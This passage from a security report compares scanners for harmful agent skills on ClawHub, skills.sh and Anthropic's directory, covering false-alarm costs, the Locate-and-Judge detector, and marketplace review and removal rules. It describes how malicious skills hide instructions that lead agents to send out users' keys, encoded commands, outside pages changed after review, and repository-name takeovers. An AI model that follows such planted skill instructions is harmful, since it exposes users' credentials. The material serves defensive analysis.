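### 160 harmful skills among 100,000

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are harmful, as the 0.16% floor implies. Guo and colleagues' results for Sentry's full scanner and VirusTotal would then give the figures below. The VirusTotal figures use its recall on real malware.

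| | Sentry, full | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.4% | 87.9% |
| False-positive rate | 23.4% | 0.1% |
| Harmful skills caught | 157 | 141 |
| Harmful skills missed | 3 | 19 |
| False alarms | About 23,400 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.7% | 58% |

With Sentry's scanner, a reviewer would open 150 flagged skills for every harmful one. At five minutes each, reviewing all the skills it flagged would take nearly 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, compared with 20 hours for those flagged by VirusTotal.

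Most of the 19 skills that VirusTotal missed would carry no known malware, such as a skill with a script that reads a key and sends it away, or an instruction that makes the agent do so. If the attacks on the marketplace were as varied as Guo and colleagues' whole collection, VirusTotal's recall would be 21.6%, so it would catch 35 of the 160 and miss 125.

Sentry's scanner might also miss more than three. At 92%, the least it can have scored on the real samples, it would miss 13.

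VirusTotal's 100 false alarms are the least reliable number in the table. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would have raised about 67 false alarms on the 67,453 skills that Koc and colleagues studied, but it flagged 5,225. Either ClawHub had about 5,000 harmful skills, far more than in any other count, or VirusTotal's false-positive rate there was closer to 7%. Some of the difference may arise because Koc and colleagues count "suspicious" results as well as "malicious" ones, and because the harmless skills Guo and colleagues chose had all already passed ClawHub's screening. At the flag rate Koc and colleagues found, VirusTotal would flag about 7,700 of the 100,000 skills, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

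When harmful skills are rare, at least half of a scanner's alarms can be correct only if its false-positive rate is no higher than its recall times the base rate, roughly 0.16% here. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner has a false-positive rate of 1.2%, among the lowest for scanners with high recall. It would catch 146 of the 160 harmful skills but raise about 1,200 false alarms, so 11% of its alarms would be correct. Even at Snyk's base rate of 1.9%, more than nine in ten alarms from Sentry's scanner would be false.

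### Triage by cost

Nobody can read 100,000 skills, and a scanner that flags a quarter of them hardly shortens the list. The usual answer is triage: a cheap filter examines everything, a more expensive method examines what the filter passes on, and people read what remains. If N is the number of skills, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs per skill of the three stages, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the first two stages pass on, the total cost is

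N·c₁ + N·p₁·c₂ + N·p₁·p₂·c₃

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the filter flagged 4.4% of skills (p₁), and the second stage flagged 17.8% of those (p₂). Suppose, using invented prices, that the filter is free, the second stage costs one cent per skill, and having a person read a skill costs $5. For 100,000 skills, the second stage would examine 4,400 at a cost of $44, and people would read about 780 at a cost of $3,900. Having people read all 100,000 would cost $500,000.

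Human review accounts for almost all of the cost, so a better second stage that halves the number of skills people read would save far more than a cheaper one. Holzbauer and colleagues' repository check cost about one cent per case, so checking all 8,153 serious alarms would have cost about $80. Reading them at five minutes each would take a person about 680 hours.

Triage lowers recall, because a later stage can't recover a skill that an earlier one dropped. Three stages that each keep 90% of the harmful skills they receive keep 73% overall. The early stages should therefore be lenient, even though they will pass on more harmless skills.

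Clone detection could further reduce how much reviewers have to read. The skills that imitated 85 brands shared 26 identical lines, so a reviewer who confirmed one of them could have found the other 84 with a text search. Grouping alarms by the text that triggered them would let a person judge each group once, as long as someone checks that the shared text is the harmful part and not a common template.

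Human review at the last stage doesn't settle every case either. Etteib and colleagues had two reviewers read 359 flagged skills, and 121 remained in dispute. The reviewers in *Do Not Mention This to the User* agreed on 94.5% of their cases. They had sandbox logs as well as the skills' text, which probably made the decisions easier.

### Locate-and-Judge: choosing what the model reads

Etteib and colleagues built a detector called Locate-and-Judge, in which an expensive language model reads only the few passages of each skill that are most likely to contain a harmful instruction.

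A small language model picks the passages by attention. When a language model processes a word, it gives a weight to each earlier word, and a high weight means that the earlier word has more influence on what the model does next. These weights are called attention. Etteib and colleagues reason that an injected instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it, so a passage that draws little attention is unlikely to be a successful attack. The detector has four steps:

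1. A parser splits SKILL.md into passages at its headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks.
2. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, reads the skill with a prompt that asks it to understand the operational instructions. The prompt never asks whether the skill is malicious.
3. The program averages the attention that the end of the prompt pays to each word of the skill, over the model's last four layers. It adds up these averages within each passage and keeps the five passages with the highest totals.
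4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, reads each of the five with a little of the surrounding text and estimates the probability that it contains a malicious instruction. The detector flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a cutoff.

Long passages tend to get higher totals in the third step because they have more words to add up. The team used 151 labelled skills to set the cutoff so that none of the harmless ones was flagged.

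In a test on 21 skills with planted attacks, ranking passages by attention put the attacked passage in the top five for 18 skills, the same number as counting suspicious keywords. The top ten included it for 20 skills when ranked by attention and still 18 when ranked by keywords. The judge recognised 11 of the 21 attacks when given the top five passages and 10 when it judged every passage, with no false alarms either way. Most of the misses therefore came from the judge rather than the ranking.

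The team next scanned 134,934 skills: 102,194 from the marketplace LobeHub, 30,228 from ClawHub and 2,512 from skills.sh. For comparison, they also ran the same judge on the full text of each skill. The judge cost about $34 with selected passages and $76 with full texts. These estimates seem to leave out the computing time for the small model. The $42 saving is less than a reviewer earns in an hour or so, although it would grow with a more expensive judge or repeated scans.

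Of the 359 flagged skills, the reviewers judged 131 to be malicious, 80 to be offensive tools that don't attack their own user, and 27 to be false alarms. The other 121 are in dispute.

| | Selected passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills found (of 131) | 109 | 81 |
| Disguised as ordinary tools (of 82) | 68 | 37 |
| Openly malicious (of 49) | 41 | 44 |
| False alarms | 23 | 7 |

Scanning selected passages found 28 more malicious skills than scanning the full text, but it also raised 16 more false alarms. Of the 27 false alarms in total, 20 came only from the selected passages, four only from the full text, and three from both. Many were skills that warn users about malware or contain passwords that no longer work and are used for testing.

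Nearly all of the detector's advantage over a judge that reads the full text comes from disguised skills, where a short payload is hidden in pages of ordinary documentation. Etteib and colleagues think the surrounding text dilutes the judge's attention to the payload. Reading the full text worked better on short installers. Of the 22 skills caught only that way, 13 had a one-line encoded command that the parser had not separated from its surroundings. The detector also doesn't target harm in scripts outside SKILL.md, so another scanner would have to cover those.

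The published precision of 83% excludes the disputed cases and the offensive tools. Both reviewers called the skill malicious for 36% of all 359 flags, which is the precision a marketplace would get if it had to act on every flag.

### Recall when people read only flagged skills

Locate-and-Judge found 109 of 131 harmful skills, a recall of 83%, but the 131 include only those that at least one of the two methods flagged. Nobody looked for harmful skills among the roughly 134,000 that neither flagged. If the three marketplaces really had 300 harmful skills (an invented number), Locate-and-Judge would have found 36% of them and the full-text judge 27%. Recall measured against flagged skills can never be lower than true recall, because it leaves out the harmful skills that every method missed.

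The two methods can still be compared without knowing the total, since 109 is more than 81, but the share each one caught can't be calculated. The detector caught 11 of the 21 planted attacks, or 52%, which gives a rough idea of its share. If it did equally well on the marketplaces, the 109 skills it found there would imply a total of about 210, though 21 test cases are too few for a precise estimate.

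The overlap between the methods gives another estimate of the total number of harmful skills. The full-text judge found 59 of the 109 skills that Locate-and-Judge found, or 54%. If it also found 54% of all the harmful skills, its 81 would imply a total of about 150. The true total is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that the methods miss skills independently. Both use DeepSeek as the judge, so a disguise that gets past one would usually get past the other.

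Reading a random sample of unflagged skills would show how many harmful ones the scanners missed, but the sample would have to be large. If the marketplaces held 300 harmful skills, 169 would be among the roughly 134,600 unflagged ones, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of those would expect to find about one. It would be more efficient to read skills that came close to being flagged, as *Do Not Mention This to the User* did with candidates that matched a pattern but showed no harmful behavior in the sandbox.

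## What do marketplaces do with the results, before and after a skill is approved?

A marketplace can respond to a bad scan result by refusing the skill, hiding it, or showing a warning and letting the user decide. ClawHub, skills.sh, and Anthropic's directory for its Claude products each handle this differently. Anthropic's directory lists plugins, which are bundles that can contain skills and connections to outside services.

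| | ClawHub | skills.sh | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can publish | Anyone who signs in through GitHub | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | People with a suitable Claude plan and write access to the plugin's repository |
| Who or what checks | SkillSpector, A.I.G and ClawScan | Claude and three security companies | An automated scan, usually followed by a person |
| When | Before a version becomes public | After somebody installs the skill | Before a version becomes public |
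| Harmful verdict | The version stays unpublished | The skill disappears from rankings and search | The version stays unpublished |
| Doubtful verdict | The skill appears with a caution | Same as for a harmful one | A reviewer decides |

### ClawHub's checks since February

In February 2026, soon after security companies exposed ClawHavoc, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal. It described these steps for every skill on ClawHub:

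1. Pack the skill's files into a ZIP file, along with a small file that gives the publisher's details and the version history.
2. Compute the ZIP file's SHA-256 hash and look it up in VirusTotal's database.
3. If VirusTotal's LLM judge, Code Insight, has already assessed that file, use its verdict. Otherwise upload the file for analysis.
4. Approve the skill if the verdict is benign, add a warning if it is suspicious, and block downloads if it is malicious.
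5. Scan every active skill again each day.

Because the ZIP file includes the publisher's details, the same skill uploaded from two accounts has two different hashes. The hash lookup stops VirusTotal from analysing the same upload twice, but it won't match a copy that an attacker uploads from a new account. Code Insight would analyse that copy from scratch and might reach a different verdict.

The daily scans made sense because antivirus engines often recognise malware only after somebody reports it. But OpenClaw warned that the partnership was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

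In February, ClawHub scanned skills after publishing them, so a new skill was apparently available for a time before any verdict. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now keeps a new version out of search and blocks its installation until the checks finish. It also refuses to publish a version if the checks repeatedly fail or run out of time. These rules can hold up harmless skills. OpenClaw mentions a timeout on the skill fitatu-diary, whose SKILL.md was under 8 kilobytes.

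ClawHub also rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because Tencent's scanner, A.I.G, can't yet inspect them. This rule is likely to block some honest authors. Python often creates these files automatically when somebody runs a script, so an author who tests a skill before uploading it may include one without noticing.

The scanners have changed too. OpenClaw once based its published audits on SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and later added A.I.G. The newest list omits VirusTotal without explanation. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it has probably lost its best detector of known malware, since VirusTotal caught more of the real malicious skills than A.I.G did in Guo and colleagues' test.

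The daily scans may have ended as well, since OpenClaw's current documentation describes a nightly scan for plugins but not for skills. According to OpenClaw's *CLI*, owners can request a new scan of their own skills, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, an author whose version fails can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. ClawHub can lift a hold after confirming a false positive, and it has an appeal form for people who have lost access to their accounts. The scan results also help attackers, because they show which lines to change. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits repeated uploads of blocked content without a real fix, but a better-disguised payload could be mistaken for a fix.

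### Reviews after installation on skills.sh

A skill appears on skills.sh without being submitted. The site lists it once somebody installs it from GitHub with Vercel's command-line program, which reports the install to the site.

According to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, a program then compares the hash of the skill's folder with that of the last version reviewed. If they differ, Claude reads the text files and calls the skill safe or suspicious. Claude is instructed to accept skills that read environment variables, contact online services or teach hacking, but to reject skills that a user couldn't check by reading, such as those with encoded commands or those containing only a link to a web page.

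Since an install triggers the review, the first person to install a new or changed skill gets it before Claude has read it.

The security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk also audit the skills, and the installer displays their results before adding a skill. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, skills.sh hides skills flagged as malicious from its rankings and search. Anyone with a direct link can still open a flagged skill's page, which shows a warning.

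According to Vercel, the site excludes a skill entirely only if it fails all three companies' audits. This must be rare, because when Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners, including those of the three companies (Gen's is Agent Trust Hub), only 2.7% of the skills were flagged by three or more. The three companies' scanners can't all have flagged a larger share than that. The rule protects honest authors from one company's mistake, but a harmful skill can stay listed if it passes just one of the audits.

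Authors can have a listing corrected, hidden or redirected by proposing a change to Vercel's GitHub repository, according to Vercel's *Contact*. That page directs people who suspect a malicious skill to Vercel's security disclosure process. Vercel's *Frequently Asked Questions*, however, advises anyone with a problem to open an issue in the skill's own repository, which for a malicious skill would mean reporting the problem to the attacker.

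Vercel doesn't describe a way to appeal an audit. On its community forum, a question from March about how to request a security review of an updated skill had 40 views and no replies.

### Reviewers in Anthropic's directory

In Anthropic's directory, a human reviewer publishes each version that passes the scan by default, according to the company. Some plugins have a more relaxed setting that publishes later versions automatically if they pass.

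The scan applies to one commit, a saved state of the repository. Some findings hold the version for a reviewer, and others cause it to fail. When a new version fails or waits for review, the directory keeps offering the last published one. If a version fails the security scan, all later versions also wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

Authors can appeal each decision once. A new commit replaces the refused version and ends the appeal, so an author who appeals has to leave the plugin unchanged while waiting.

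Anthropic's directory has stricter rules than the other two marketplaces. Anthropic prohibits hidden or encoded instructions, and skills that tell Claude to fetch more instructions from outside sources. It also requires developers to own or control any online service their software connects to, but plugins may use connectors Anthropic has approved. Research-lookup, the paper-finding skill that sends questions to OpenRouter, would seem to break this rule unless OpenRouter is an approved connector.

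Anthropic gives some plugins an "Anthropic Verified" badge after extra quality and safety checks, but warns users that there are limits to what it can review.

### When approval goes out of date

An approved skill can become harmful when its author changes it, as happened with the fake Paperclip skills. ClawHub and Anthropic's directory check a new version before anyone can install it. On skills.sh, the new files reach users as soon as they are on GitHub.

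A skill can also become harmful without any change to its files. For example, its instructions might tell the agent to follow the setup steps on a web page that is harmless during the review but contains a malicious command a month later. The folder's hash would stay the same, so skills.sh would not review the skill again, and a new scan of the copy on ClawHub would cover the same text. Anthropic's ban on outside instructions directly addresses this problem. Installers pose the same problem, since research-lookup's command runs whatever program Parallel's site offers that day.

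The third danger is a change of owner. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory identify a repository by its GitHub account and name. If the owner renames the account, GitHub redirects the old address, but somebody else can register the old account name, create a repository with the old name, and supply files to anyone who installs the skill through the marketplace. GitHub prevents this only for repositories with enough downloads.

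Holzbauer and colleagues looked for such repositories by registering abandoned account names and checking whether GitHub would let them reuse the old repository names, without creating any repositories. GitHub would have allowed this for seven repositories. Five of them supplied 77 skills on skills.sh, and the other two supplied 44 on SkillsDirectory. Most of these skills had few users. On skills.sh the median was 25 downloads, although one skill had 2,032. The team has kept the account names so that nobody else can take them.

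The true number is probably higher, because the team tested only repositories with at least five stars. Holzbauer and colleagues advised both marketplaces to distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

### Installed copies after removal

Removing a skill from a marketplace usually leaves installed copies in place. ClawHub's installer copies the files into a folder on the user's computer, where they stay until the user deletes them. Anthropic's directory is a partial exception, because after an author delists a plugin, installed copies stop receiving updates and "may be removed".

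Deleting the folder isn't always enough either. For example, the command that the project-init skill adds to Claude Code's settings would remain after deletion. Anyone who ran a password stealer also has to replace the stolen passwords and keys. A marketplace would therefore help victims more by contacting people who installed a harmful skill than by quietly removing the listing. The three marketplaces don't promise to do this in their published rules.

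### What safeguards cost honest authors

Marketplaces already use some of the standard defences against these problems, often only in part:

| Measure | In use | Missing from the three marketplaces' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | ClawHub stores numbered versions, and Anthropic approves single commits | Stored copies on skills.sh |
| Proof of who published | GitHub sign-in on ClawHub, and a check of repository access at Anthropic | Signatures for all skills, and any login on skills.sh |
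| Reserved names | ClawHub ties plugin names to their owners | Protection against lookalike names |
| Permission limits | ClawHub asks authors to declare the access they need | Enforcement while a skill runs |
| Rescanning on change | All three | Checks on linked pages |

ClawHub identifies each version of a skill by its files and number. An author who withdraws a version can't reuse its number for different files. Users can also pin a skill, which stops ClawHub's program from updating it. A pin blocks harmful updates, but it also blocks security fixes.

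Some programmers wait a few days before installing any new release. This would have avoided the harmful Python packages in the Paperclip campaign, which defenders spotted quickly, but it would have helped less against the skills, which stayed on skills.sh for three weeks.

A signature shows which account or organisation released a file, but not whether that publisher is honest. It would help users tell a real company's skill from an imitation, as NVIDIA's signatures do for its own skills. It wouldn't help if an attacker signed with a new account or took over an old one.

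ClawHub has a related feature called trusted publishing, which lets a GitHub workflow release new versions without a stored ClawHub password. So far it works only for plugins. It removes one secret that attackers could steal, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the TrojanPony attacker, whose stolen token could change the files in a developer's repositories. It also takes work to set up, and authors still have to publish the first version another way.

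Publishers sometimes claim names that users associate with another organisation. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) drew attention to this problem in June. A scope is the owner's part of a package name, such as `@openclaw` in `@openclaw/dronzer`. ClawHub now accepts a scoped plugin only from an account that can publish for that owner. It also refuses "official", "verified" and similar words as topic labels for skills.

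An organisation whose name is already taken can file a public claim with evidence, which staff review. This puts the burden on the rightful owner, and somebody who chose the same name in good faith could lose it. The process also doesn't stop names that differ by one character, which the FakeGit attackers used.

When an owner deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves its short name for 30 days. After that, someone else could presumably use the name, but an old install command should not fetch the new skill because the command also includes the owner's name.

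Permission limits would still restrict a malicious skill that every scanner had missed. Research-lookup needs only one key and access to a few web addresses. If the program that runs the agent blocked everything else, a tampered copy couldn't send the key to another server. ClawHub's declarations only inform users and scanners and don't enforce such limits.

Enforcing the declarations today would break many legitimate skills. Unit 42 reported that most skills behave differently from what they declare, and Wu and colleagues attributed most mismatches to oversight. Authors would have to list every file, program and address their skill uses, and update the list whenever the skill changed. Permission limits also can't prevent harm done with access a skill needs. An email skill must be able to send email, so it could send a private message to the wrong person.

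Rescanning every version gives scanners more chances to make mistakes. If a scanner wrongly stopped 5% of harmless versions at random, an author who released ten versions would have a 40% chance of at least one delay. But successive versions share most of their text, so mistakes aren't random, and the delays would fall repeatedly on the same authors, mainly those whose skills handle credentials or run installers. Marketplaces could reduce this burden by showing reviewers only what changed since the last approved version.

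### Grouping copies and crediting sources

The marketplaces already limit some kinds of duplication. Vercel merges install counts when the same owner's skill appears under several names or repositories. ClawHub lets owners merge two of their own skills, which turns the old name into a redirect. Anthropic's directory refuses a second submission of the same repository and folder. ClawHub also prohibits flooding the site with near-identical skills, but it judges large catalogues by whether their entries are distinct, maintained and useful, rather than by size alone.

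Apart from ClawHub's ban on flooding, these measures depend on names, owners or addresses, so they don't detect a copy that another author publishes under a new name. A marketplace could instead run a clone detector, show one representative of each family in search results, and link to the variants. Users would see fewer repeats, and reviewers could compare a variant with an approved skill instead of reading it from scratch.

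Deciding which skills belong to a family is difficult. If a marketplace treated every cluster in Zhu and colleagues' clone graph as a family, one skill would represent 45% of the collection. A safer rule would group a skill with the family's representative only if the two are directly similar, and would keep every variant available through a link.

Choosing the representative is also hard. The earliest copy is the best candidate for the original, but it may be abandoned or contain a flaw that a later author fixed. The most installed copy may come from an aggregator, or its install count may be false. Vercel noticed people inflating their counts within days of opening skills.sh. Choosing either copy would make some honest authors less visible. For example, a Spanish translation of a skill could be listed under the English version, although Spanish speakers would prefer the translation.

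Crediting the source would make up for some of this, but ClawHub publishes every skill under MIT-0, a licence that lets anyone reuse and republish the work without naming its author. ClawHub also prohibits republishing another person's skill without permission, but MIT-0 already gives that permission for skills that their authors uploaded there, so the ban matters mainly for work copied from elsewhere. For example, someone who copies a skill from a GitHub project whose licence requires credit has no right to drop that condition on ClawHub.

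A marketplace could require authors to name the skill they started from, and use a clone detector to suggest a likely source when they leave the field blank. Authors of independent but similar skills would need a way to reject the suggestion.

Clone detection could also help a marketplace decide what else to review after it removes a skill. ClawHub's rules let it remove other content associated with an abusive publisher. This works when one account uploads hundreds of harmful skills, but not when an attacker uses thousands of accounts, as in FakeGit. In that case, a marketplace would need to search for the payload in every publisher's skills and review close copies of the removed skill separately.

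Marketplaces should keep relatives that contain the payload unavailable until someone has checked them, even if their publishers were also victims. Relatives that share only the harmless body should stay up during the review, because they may include the original that the attacker copied. The three marketplaces' published rules don't describe such a review.

### Advice and binding rules

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes the Agentic Skills Top 10, an advisory list of risks. OpenClaw uses the list to guide ClawScan's reviews, which look for problems such as prompt injection, exposed credentials and unsafe execution.

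The marketplaces' own terms set most of the rules for publishers but require much less of the operators. Publishers in Anthropic's directory must keep a channel open for reports of security flaws, and Anthropic may test their software at any time and remove it if it falls short. The same terms don't require Anthropic to monitor what it lists. In its *Terms of use*, Vercel offers skills.sh without any warranty and tells users to review a skill before installing it on an important computer.

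Stealing passwords through a skill is a crime, and copyright can protect a skill's text and code. These laws apply to attackers and copiers, and don't require a marketplace to scan skills or warn people who installed a harmful one. Laws on product security, consumer protection or online platforms might impose those duties in some countries, depending on whether they treat a skill as a product and its marketplace as a seller or a host.
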